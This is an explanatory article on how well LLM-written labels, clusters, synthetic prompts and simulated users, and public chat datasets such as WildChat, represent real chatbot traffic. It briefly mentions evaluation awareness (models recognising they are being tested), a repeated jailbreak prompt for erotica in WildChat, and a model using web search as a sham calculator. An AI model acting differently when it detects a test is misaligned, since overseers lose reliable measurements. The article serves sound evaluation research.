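# How well LLM-generated descriptions of user traffic represent what real users ask

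## What a description of user traffic is and how its accuracy is measured

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model's user traffic is everything that people and programs send to it over a given period. Production traffic is the traffic of a released product, not prompts written for a test. Companies store some of these conversations as chat logs, but their staff rarely read them and outside researchers can rarely get them. Both groups instead work from descriptions that a language model produces by labeling conversations, sorting them into groups, writing new messages that resemble them, or playing the part of a user. Published figures on what people do with chatbots come largely from such descriptions, as do many pre-release safety tests. If the descriptions differ from what users ask, the figures and tests are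 inaccurate too, often by an amount that researchers can measure.

### Why descriptions stand in for logs

The logs are too large for anyone to read in full. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). For its public statistics, OpenAI classifies a sample of 100,000 messages a month, or about one in 750,000 at the mid-2025 rate. Even that sample would take a person about seven working weeks to read at ten seconds a message.

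People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and quarrels, so privacy rules out reading many of the conversations that analysts could feasibly read. OpenAI therefore uses classifiers to sort messages into a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories, "without any human reading them". Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) presents the company's tool, which groups similar conversations and shows its analysts only the groups.

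Researchers outside the AI companies find it even harder to study real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, concede that labs usually cannot share these conversations with academics or safety organisations, so the best evidence on how models behave often stays with the companies that built them. The companies do publish summary statistics, but outsiders cannot re-analyse them. To get real conversations without relying on the companies, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. Many other researchers resort to WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from people who used a free chatbot and agreed to the release.

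### Four kinds of description

An invented conversation shows what each kind of description preserves. A tenant who has moved out of a flat types, "landlord kept 400 of my deposit for repainting, lived there 3 yrs, can he do that". The model explains that the answer depends on local law and the state of the walls. The tenant replies "ok write him an email, not too rude", gets a draft, writes "shorter", and leaves.

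The shortest description is a label, which a language model picks after reading the category definitions. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, uses a taxonomy that would probably class the tenant's opening question as practical guidance or seeking information, and the request for an email as writing. A separate classifier would mark the question as "asking" and the request as "doing". OpenAI labels each message separately, so its labels capture both purposes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same topics but gave each conversation only one label to limit the cost, which would leave out one of the tenant's two purposes.

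A cluster is a group of similar conversations that an algorithm finds without a list of categories fixed in advance. A language model then gives the group a title, perhaps "Help tenants dispute deductions from rental deposits". This title is much more specific than "practical guidance", but it leaves out the three years, the 400 and the worry about rudeness.

A synthetic prompt is a user message written by a language model. Often one model first summarizes a real message in one line, such as "a tenant asks whether a landlord may deduct repainting costs from a deposit", and another model writes a new message from that summary. The second model might write, "Hello! I recently moved out of my apartment, and my landlord is withholding part of my security deposit to cover repainting. Could you explain whether this is legal?" This message keeps the topic but adds a greeting and tidier sentences,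 and it omits the length of the tenancy, which the real message gave and which affects the answer.

A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with a chatbot. It receives a goal, such as "recover a deposit from a landlord", and replies to each of the chatbot's answers. Where a real tenant might write only "shorter", the simulated one may well thank the chatbot and explain how stressful the move has been. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users the same tasks that real people had brought to chatbots. The simulated users offered much more praise and disclosed more about themselves than the real people had.

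### Where error enters

Three steps separate the tenant from a safety test. Somebody collects part of the traffic as logs, a model writes descriptions from those logs, and engineers build tests from the descriptions.

Coverage error arises at the first link because the logs omit or over-represent some users or uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but excluded Temporary Chats, company accounts, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The tenant's conversation would have been excluded if the tenant had attached the lease.

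Labelling error arises when a model puts a conversation in the wrong category, for example by filing an email to a landlord under work because the tone is businesslike. Generation error arises because synthetic prompts or simulated users differ from real ones.

The separation of coverage from labelling has a precedent in *TED-On* (2019), which adapted a framework for survey errors to data from websites and social media. It kept the framework's division between errors of representation (who is in the data) and errors of measurement (what the data record about them). When a model writes the data as well as sorting it, there is a third type, generation error.

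Each link takes its input from the one before, so even a perfect classifier produces skewed statistics from skewed logs, and a generator that uses those statistics produces a skewed test. Errors can also offset each other. Williams and colleagues studied deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real conversation prefixes (conversations cut off after a chosen user message) and graders count how often it misbehaves. Some of the forecast error came from using prefixes from an earlier period, and some from differences between the test environment and the live product. These two errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled, so an accurate forecast is only weak evidence that every link was sound.

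### Accurate about whom, when and for what

The accuracy of a description depends on which population it is meant to describe. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. The figures may be very accurate for individual accounts but still give a poor picture of how OpenAI's models are used overall.

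The period a description covers matters just as much. According to United Nations University, over 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Applying the 2024 figure to 2025 would have produced an error of more than 17 percentage points, even if every message had been labelled correctly.

A description's usefulness also depends on its purpose, which is easier to overlook. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. The category is fine for estimating how much advice people seek, but close to useless for testing medical safety, however reliably the classifier applies it.

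Even the ranking of methods can depend on which reference queries they are compared with. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compared nine ways of prompting a model to write shopping queries. The same two came closest to every set of reference queries, but the order of the rest changed. Ranking the methods against one in-house set gave almost the same order as ranking them against real traffic, with a Kendall's tau of 0.944 (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Tau was only 0.5 for another in-house set, which people had written from persona cards in a more first-person style.

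### The measures

Prevalence is the share of messages or conversations that fall in a category. Most published statistics about user traffic are prevalences. Most of the measures below assess either whether the labels used to calculate prevalences are correct or how much two sets of prevalences differ.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers, either two people or a person and a model, agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share p of the items and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For example, if each labeller calls half of all messages work-related, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) compared a model's labels with the majority label of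 three human raters on 560 messages, half flagged by the model and half drawn at random by the researchers. The labels matched on 77.9% of the messages, and kappa was 0.566.

Raw agreement overstates labellers' reliability most when a category is rare. If two people each flag 20 of 1,000 messages as threatening, and only 5 of those messages are the same, they still agree on 97% of the messages. They would agree on about 96% by chance alone, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.23.

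Agreement also depends on the mix of conversations. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether the user's task had been completed in 300 WildChat conversations, drawn equally from those a model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. The researchers agreed with each other on 62%, for a kappa of only 0.25. One agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. When they reweighted the same labels to match WildChat as a whole, where the model's three labels are far from equally common, these estimates rose to 72% and 81%, so the researcher who had agreed less with the model now agreed more.

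Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of category shares. If real traffic is 50% advice, 30% writing and 20% code, and a synthetic set is 60%, 30% and 10%, the differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, and the distance is 10 points. One in ten synthetic messages would have to change category for the shares to match. The measure misses differences within a category, so a coarse taxonomy can make two sets look closer than they are.

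Jensen-Shannon divergence also measures how much the category shares of two sets differ, but its unit is harder to interpret. It is the average of the two sets' departures from a pool that combines them in equal parts. A set's departure is the average, over its items, of the logarithm of the item's category share in the set divided by that category's share in the pool. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no category in common. The shares in the last example give about 0.016.

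That number is hard to interpret without knowing how real users score against other real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) provides this baseline. It matches WildChat conversations with similar ones by different users, sorts the users' behaviour into 500 clusters, and reports scores of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The gaps were much larger for the 24 simulated users it tested. The best score was 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, the latter from a model trained on WildChat itself.

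Discriminator win rate is measured directly on text. A judge, usually another language model, sees a real text and a synthetic one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the synthetic text, and 50% is parity. The score depends heavily on the judge, since one that guesses at random would produce a win rate of about 50% for any synthetic text.

Multiplicative error, the larger of two rates divided by the smaller, suits rare events. Forecasts of half and double the true rate both have an error of 2. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show one bad habit, the use of web search as a sham calculator, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The rate after release was 35.2, an error of about 21. The forecast missed by only 0.03 percentage points, which would barely change total variation distance. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so Williams and colleagues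 add half an event to every count and one to every total before calculating the rates.

### Looking real and matching the whole

Win rates measure texts one at a time, while the two distances measure a whole collection, so a description can do well on one and badly on the other. A thousand copies of the tenant's first message would reach parity with any discriminator, because a real person might type each one, but they would represent user traffic very poorly. A set can also have exactly the right share of every topic but consist of messages no human would write.

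*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real search queries from a Danish production system with three synthetic sets. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, compared with 97.5% of those in the synthetic question set. A single well-formed question can't be identified as synthetic from its form alone, since real users write them too. Even in the synthetic set closest to the real queries in average length (6.5 words against 7.0), only 0.2% of queries were one word long, compared with 8.8% of real queries.

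A mismatch between synthetic and real questions can change a test score. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examines a system that looks up pages to answer questions about class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. The synthetic questions were spread across the whole collection of pages, while the real ones were mostly about a few. A dummy system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

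The kind of accuracy a test needs depends on what it is meant to measure. One plausible conversation may be enough to show that a model can fail in a certain way. Item-level realism matters in such a test because an unrealistic conversation can lead the model to recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Estimating how often the model will fail in use requires the whole distribution of user messages, including the dull one-word ones.

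Item-level realism depends on the item's length. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers gave a tool for writing more natural prompts to an automated auditor, a model that plays users to probe another model. The win rate of the auditor's opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, close to parity. The win rate of its full conversations did not improve, and the judge still cited their neat story arcs and harmful scenarios in its reasoning.

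## Who and what public chat datasets capture

No public dataset is a random sample of a commercial chatbot's conversations. Researchers have instead offered free access to a model, run websites where visitors compare models, collected links to conversations that users posted, or paid people to chat. Each method attracts particular people and captures particular uses, so the datasets have coverage error before anyone labels the messages.

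### WildChat: free access in exchange for consent

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, where developers host demonstrations of AI models. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. Both were free and required no account, but before visitors could type, they had to accept and then confirm an agreement on the collection and sharing of their data. The public dataset, now called WildChat-1M, has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, dated April 2023 to May 2024.

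Hugging Face is familiar mainly to programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the people who used WildChat's chatbots there were an unusual group. Many of them probably also had a reason to avoid the official product. OpenAI reserved GPT-4 for paying ChatGPT subscribers at the time, and it did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, which together account for about 30% of WildChat's IP addresses. The researchers also affected the data when they suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because of its cost.

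Anonymity and consent notices could affect behaviour in opposite ways. When a chatbot requires no account, people may type things they would never attach to their names. But Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShareChat* that people who know researchers are watching behave more respectably than they would in private. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, and 88.5% of the toxic messages were sexual, which suggests that the consent notice did not inhibit everybody. Nobody knows, however, how many people read the notice and left without asking what they had planned to, such as a medical question.

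A small number of enthusiasts also wrote a great deal of WildChat. One prompt for tricking the model into writing erotica appears 3,903 times, from 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that over a third of more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat-1M involved generating fiction, with heavy users dominating. One person returned to the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. When Anthropic ran its Clio tool on WildChat, it found a large share of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which were not among the top uses of its own Claude.ai. How common a use is among WildChat conversations is therefore a poor guide to how common it is among WildChat users, let alone chatbot users in general.

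### Scripts in the later WildChat data

The chatbots stayed online, and the expanded dataset, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Its name refers to the 4.8 million conversations the project collected. According to Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, the public version has about 3.2 million, after filtering for toxicity. Because the filtering removed a third of the conversations, and not at random, the public version can't be used to estimate how often people make harmful requests.

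WildChat also contains a lot of text that no person typed into a chat window. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares WildChat with a commercial chatbot, counts a conversation as "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the dataset share its first 500 characters. By that definition, 39% of WildChat-4.8M is templated, and all of those conversations come from 774 templates. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for an online game. Others are instructions to translate recipes into French, decide whether a text is a job description, or label the names and concepts in financial documents. Some people evidently wrote programs that sent requests to the free chatbot instead of OpenAI's paid API.

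Such requests are real traffic, since somebody wanted the answers, and AI companies receive many of them through their APIs. But a few people running scripts can send so many requests that they obscure what everyone else asks. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024; the exception is a Midjourney template with 145,547 copies. The average user message grew from 296 tokens (word fragments) in WildChat-1M to 1,993 in the expanded dataset, while the average conversation shrank from 2.5 exchanges to 1.6. Scripts that paste in long instructions and never reply would produce both changes.

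Hicke and Tomlinson's definition of templated conversations misses any template shorter than 500 characters. Even after they removed the templated conversations, the later months had implausible numbers of users. They therefore based their main analysis on conversations before September 2024, a sensible precaution that excludes the newest eleven months of the data.

Counting users is even harder because WildChat has no accounts. Researchers instead treat each hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the network address behind a request, as one user. A person who switches from home internet to mobile data counts as two users, while everyone in an office may count as one. Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks by dropping addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses, under 0.2% of the total,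 but they accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the dataset. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. Some users who appear only once may be regulars whose addresses change, but researchers can't tell from the data.

### People comparing models, and people paid to chat

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They used a demo page for an open chatbot called Vicuna or Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors can compare two models' answers side by side. Many visitors came to test models rather than to get something done. Anthropic found that prompts probing the limits of AI systems were more common in this dataset than on Claude.ai, and one large cluster was titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing LMSYS-Chat-1M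 and WildChat, highlights a cluster of chemistry conversations in the first and a cluster of Midjourney prompts in the second.

Before release, the LMSYS researchers removed conversations in which they found personally identifiable information. This probably excluded a disproportionate number of CVs, complaint letters and medical histories. The WildChat team instead tried to delete the identifying details and keep the rest of the conversation.

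Repetition is common in LMSYS too. Suh and Chang removed exact duplicates, texts that appeared in several datasets, and conversations with a much-repeated opening. This left 54% of the English conversations in LMSYS, compared with 60% in WildChat-1M and 95% in ShareChat. Their filter for openings flagged any seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times, so it may have caught some common phrases as well as templates.

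A later release from the same site, Arena Human Preference 140K, has 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Visitors wrote their own prompts and chose the better of two anonymous answers, declared a tie, or rejected both. If they continued, the site passed the conversation so far to a new pair of models. A long Arena conversation may therefore involve several models in turn, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

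HH-RLHF is the furthest from ordinary use. To collect training data, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to its models and choose between two replies at each step. Some workers asked for help with tasks such as writing and planning. Others were told to provoke harmful replies and select the more harmful one, so the number of hostile messages reflects those instructions rather than the habits of any group of users.

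### Conversations people chose to share

ShareGPT.com was a website where people published their ChatGPT conversations. Several versions of the resulting dataset circulate under the name ShareGPT. The processing included removing inappropriate or low-quality examples and splitting long conversations. Zhao and colleagues found that 92% of the dataset's messages were in English and that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 0.16% of user messages. That rate may be low as much because of the cleaning as because of what users wrote.

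ShareChat is newer and broader, with 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 across ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Yan and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for addresses in the format that chatbots use for shared conversations, then visited the pages and copied their contents. A conversation could be included only if its user had created a link, the archive had recorded the address, and the page still worked when the researchers visited it.

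Yan and colleagues present sharing after the fact as a remedy for the observer effect, since users were not taking part in a study when they typed. This is an advantage over WildChat, but it introduces a different bias that may well be larger, because people share conversations that are funny, impressive or useful to someone else. The tenant with the deposit dispute would have little reason to publish that conversation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses both datasets to study political conversations, therefore treats ShareChat as evidence of what people make public and does not estimate from either dataset how often AI users discuss politics.

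The same doubt applies to ShareChat's other distinctive features. Its conversations average 4.6 exchanges, and the moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, less than half the rate in WildChat. People on commercial platforms may talk longer and more politely, or they may choose not to share their short or obscene conversations. Yan and colleagues also find that 63.3% of Perplexity messages seek information, against 34.2% on ChatGPT, and conclude that users match their requests to each platform's strengths. That is easy to believe for Perplexity, which is built around web search, but the smaller differences between platforms could just as easily come from differences in what people share.

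The mix of platforms depends heavily on how researchers find the links. Grok supplied 10% of the conversations in ShareChat and about a third of those in *sharetrawl*, a larger collection that builds on ShareChat's list and had 244,484 conversations by September 2026. This difference is not evidence that Grok's popularity tripled.

Comparing a dataset of shared chats with a consent-based one doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with the American part of WildChat and cautions that the two also differ in geography and model version.

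### WildChat against Bing Copilot

Measuring WildChat's bias directly requires logs from an ordinary product. Hicke and Tomlinson had such logs from Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine. They drew two samples of conversations from April to September 2024. The first contained about 1,000 conversations a day, 175,061 in all, and was used to describe the overall mix of use. The second contained 812,650 conversations from 11,905 people. It included about 250 people for each number of active days, from one up to 50 or more, to ensure there were enough heavy users.

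A language model sorted the Copilot and WildChat conversations by purpose. Information lookup (simple factual queries) and text generation (writing or editing something for the user) account for most of the contrast between the two datasets. Over the study period, lookup fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. In WildChat, lookup fell from 32.2% to 16.6%, and text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3%.

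The final figures are the fairest to compare, because both series end in the late summer of 2024 but the WildChat figures start in 2023. At that point, Copilot conversations were about three times as likely as WildChat conversations to be lookups, and WildChat conversations were nearly five times as likely as Copilot conversations to be requests for text. An estimate of what Copilot's users wanted based on WildChat would therefore have got the product's main use wrong.

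Hicke and Tomlinson also compared subjects, after grouping users by how many days they were active. These are some of the shares, in per cent:

| Subject | Copilot, 1–10 days | Copilot, 26 or more days | WildChat, 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
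| Home and auto | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Frequent Copilot users do more programming and creative writing than occasional ones, and they ask less about cars, holidays and gadgets. Even WildChat's occasional users show the same pattern, much more strongly. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat most resembles Copilot's most active users. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between WildChat and Copilot fell from 0.34 for Copilot's least active group to 0.26 for its most active group when comparing purposes, and from 0.28 to 0.19 when comparing subjects.

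WildChat is closer to heavy users than to occasional users, but it still differs substantially from them. Heavy users did far less creative writing than appears in WildChat. Health takes up a larger share of heavy users' conversations than of occasional users', but a smaller share of WildChat than of either group's conversations. Saying that WildChat represents power users therefore understates how unusual the dataset is.

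The Copilot data give little support to the idea that occasional users turn into heavy ones, or that WildChat therefore shows where everyone's use is heading. People who went on to use Copilot often were already different in their earliest conversations, and individuals changed very little over time. The overall mix shifted mainly because newcomers had different habits. A site that attracts unusual people will therefore keep recording unusual use.

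#### How good a yardstick is Copilot?

The Copilot data also come from one product at one time. The sample covers people who used the English-language interface in 2024, whereas only 53% of WildChat-1M's messages are in English. Copilot was part of a search engine, and some people typed "facebook" just to reach the site. Such website navigation made up 5.3% of Copilot conversations at the start of the period and was almost absent from WildChat. A chatbot without a search engine would probably get fewer lookups than Copilot.

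The sampling may also exaggerate the gap. To follow people from their first conversation, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March 2024 and drew both samples from the remaining users. This removed most established regular users, the group most like WildChat's users. The exclusion is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in text generation, but the true gap between WildChat and all Copilot traffic is probably somewhat smaller than reported.

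Rutgers University's newer *State of the Prompt* offers a rough check. It summarizes 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of people in the United States. Health and medicine was the largest of its 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. The categories and years differ from Hicke and Tomlinson's, and these panelists also volunteered. Still, health is more prominent among both Copilot's users and the Rutgers panel than in WildChat, as one would expect if most people ask about their symptoms somewhere other than an anonymous demonstration site.

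### One set of categories, several pictures of AI use

The AI Observatory combines existing chat datasets to try to offset the peculiarities of each. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the project, by Shayne Longpre, Anka Reuel and others, brought together 24,521 conversations from seven datasets. About 5,000 people held these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. The researchers wanted an independent check on company reports, and Longpre told Guo that "No single company report tells the whole story". Combining sources covers more models and users, but the overall percentages depend on how much each source contributes.

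The Observatory's taxonomy makes it possible to see how far the picture changes from source to source. Suh and Chang had a language model apply it to English conversations from three datasets. A conversation could belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Conversations that contain | WildChat-1M | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 62.1 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
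| Technology | 45.3 | 46.5 | 66.1 |
| Health and relationships | 37.3 | 35.3 | 36.1 |
| Adult and illicit content | 4.6 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| Requests for advice or recommendations | 29.0 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| Follow-ups that build on the earlier task | 30.2 | 22.4 | 60.5 |

Most ShareGPT conversations involve asking for advice, compared with 29% in each of the other two datasets. Part of that gap is due to length, since ShareGPT's conversations are the longest of the three and a longer conversation has more chances to include any given category. The share of conversations involving health and relationships hardly varies across the datasets. Some findings would therefore hold in a different dataset, but it is difficult to know in advance which ones.

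The row for adult and illicit content conflicts with the moderation results. Zhao and colleagues found about twice the rate of toxic user messages in WildChat as in LMSYS (6.05% against 3.08%), but in this table LMSYS has more than twice WildChat's share of adult and illicit content. The two studies measured different things, but filtering is a likely cause, so which dataset looks more toxic may depend on which copy a researcher downloads. Suh and Chang's copy of WildChat-1M had 837,989 conversations, a fifth fewer than the original, probably because the freely downloadable version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

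### Telling the datasets apart

Category shares don't show differences within a category, so Suh and Chang also tried a more open-ended test from computer vision. They trained a classifier to predict which dataset a conversation came from.

A simple statistical model identified which of seven chat datasets a conversation came from 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing, using essentially only the user's messages. The data consisted of 50,000 English conversations from each of the two WildChats, LMSYS, Arena, ShareChat, ShareGPT and HH-RLHF. Giveaways such as the placeholders that LMSYS uses for names were deleted, and every chatbot reply was replaced with a blank marker. A language model turned the remaining text into numbers, from which the statistical model learned to predict the source. Its accuracy was measured on conversations it had not seen.

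The classifier was best at recognizing conversations from HH-RLHF, which were collected from paid workers, and identified 86.0% of them correctly. It did worst on WildChat-4.8M, at 25.7%, mostly because it confused that dataset with WildChat-1M. Datasets collected in similar ways could still contain different kinds of conversations. In a two-way test, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier separated LMSYS from Arena 77.4% of the time, although both came from the same site two years apart. It separated ShareGPT from ShareChat, both made up of shared conversations, 86.8% of the time.

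User text distinguishes WildChat-1M, LMSYS and ShareChat much better than conversation length does. In a three-way test of which dataset a conversation came from, the full user text gave 72.5% accuracy and the first message alone gave 68.8%. The number of turns and words gave only 38.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Capitalization also made little difference.

Suh and Chang then asked whether the Observatory's categories could account for the differences. For each pair among WildChat-1M, LMSYS and ShareGPT, they selected equal numbers of conversations with the same average length and the same shares of every topic, function and type of follow-up. If the datasets differed only in these respects, accuracy should have dropped to about 50%. Instead it fell from 78.7% to 74.9% for WildChat and LMSYS, from 86.2% to 83.2% for WildChat and ShareGPT, and from 83.4% to 77.4% for LMSYS and ShareGPT.

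The reverse procedure worked much better. Selecting conversations with similar classifier scores, regardless of category, also removed most of the category differences. For LMSYS and ShareGPT, the total variation distance between their distributions of functions fell from 13.05 points to 1.57, close to the 1.27 found between random halves of one dataset. The classifier evidently detects most of the differences that the taxonomy records, as well as many that it doesn't.

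The matching equalized each category separately, so the two sides could still differ in how categories combined. For instance, one could have more creative writing about technology. The matching also equalized average lengths but not the distribution of lengths. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common method of reweighting WildChat until its topics match the shares that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT. Reweighting would correct the topic shares, but the messages within each topic would still be the ones that WildChat's users wrote.

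These results don't show which dataset is most representative. The classifier's accuracy measures how much two datasets differ from each other, but representativeness depends on how closely each one matches live traffic, which wasn't among the seven datasets tested. The accuracy for ShareChat and WildChat would be the same if either one were a perfect sample of all chatbot traffic. The results also don't show why the datasets differ, because recruitment, incentives, models and dates all changed together from one dataset to the next.

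### The case for WildChat

Even so, WildChat has a good claim to be the best public record of what people ask chatbots. Its users brought their own requests, unlike the workers behind HH-RLHF. They wanted answers more often than they wanted to test a model, but we can't be confident that the same is true of LMSYS or Arena users. Because the chatbots logged every conversation, the dataset includes dull and embarrassing ones as well as those that someone might have shared. The Rutgers panel probably represents the American public better, but Rutgers publishes only totals, so nobody outside the project can read the conversations, relabel them or run them through a new model.

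Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that WildChat is broad. They trained a separate copy of the same small language model on the opening prompts of each of several datasets, then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. The WildChat copy predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and in Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote, better than any copy except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. This shows that WildChat covers much of what the other public datasets contain, but not that it covers what they all miss, such as the conversations of people who have never heard of Hugging Face.

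Researchers can reduce some of the known faults by removing templates, using only conversations up to August 2024, and limiting how many conversations any one address contributes. But filtering can also make the data less representative. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew its 100,000 conversations from WildChat after excluding any with an immediate refusal and any tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. That may be reasonable for a study of failures that users don't notice, but the resulting sample doesn't represent WildChat's traffic, and it represents ChatGPT's even less.

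The dataset's age is harder to fix. The newest conversations in WildChat-4.8M date from July 2025, so they were 16 months old by December 2026, and most of the conversations without the script problem date from before September 2024. The dataset therefore contains no requests to 2026 models that can work by themselves for hours.

WildChat is too unreliable to be the only source for estimates of how common a topic is among chatbot users. A skewed set of conversations may still work for a safety test, provided that it triggers the same failures as live traffic. WildChat is also the best public source for discovering that a kind of use exists at all. Because they had the messages, Gupta and colleagues were able to find people who had asked for variations on one story for months. A chart of topics would have grouped those people with everyone else under "writing".

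## What company usage statistics count and leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish statistics about their live traffic, which outsiders use WildChat to approximate. Each company draws its figures from particular products, accounts and weeks, so these statistics also have coverage error. Outsiders can rarely measure that error because they would need the conversations the company left out.

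### The traffic behind the figures

OpenAI's Signals figures leave out Codex and the accounts that employers and universities manage, so OpenAI warns that they probably understate business and technical use. It publishes separate figures for organisations.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* for the release that ran to December 2025 also excludes users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. The exclusion of banned accounts matters most for safety. OpenAI bans people for misuse, so an estimate from this sample of how often people ask for harmful help would probably be too low.

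The global figures have little sampling error, but the breakdowns have more. A topic with a 10% share has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points in a month's sample of 100,000 messages, and about 2.6 points in a subset of 500. OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can work out what a particular message contained.

For the first edition of its Economic Index, in February 2025, Anthropic took about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Software and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of the work conversations. *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), put the share of such tasks on Claude.ai at 35% of all conversations, including the 42% that were personal and the 12% that were coursework. Because the later figure includes conversations that weren't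 about work, coding may well have grown as a share of work.

The newer editions also cover Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. They include only API requests sent directly to Anthropic, not those sent through other companies' cloud services. A copy of the February 2026 data, posted with the paper *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, labels the chat sample "Claude AI (Free, Pro, and Max)", which leaves out the Team and Enterprise plans.

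One-week samples also depend heavily on the week. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic (2026) switched to continuous sampling for the June 2026 edition and found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

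The best evidence on use inside organisations comes from Microsoft. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 5.5 million sessions with M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that Microsoft sells alongside its office software, and estimates that 82% to 89% of its use is for work. The sample excludes educational institutions and European customers' data that Microsoft must store in Europe under its EU Data Boundary. It also excludes actions taken directly in a document or inbox, such as having Copilot summarize an email thread in Outlook.

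The study describes one way employees use AI. Programming requests fell as a share of Copilot conversations during summer 2025, and Counts and colleagues think programmers may have moved to tools built into their code editors. A company that relied on the chat figures could conclude that its staff were using AI less for programming when they were using it more.

### Uses that tend to escape every source

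Some kinds of traffic are missing from most company statistics and public datasets, or can't be separated from the rest. How much traffic this affects is seldom known.

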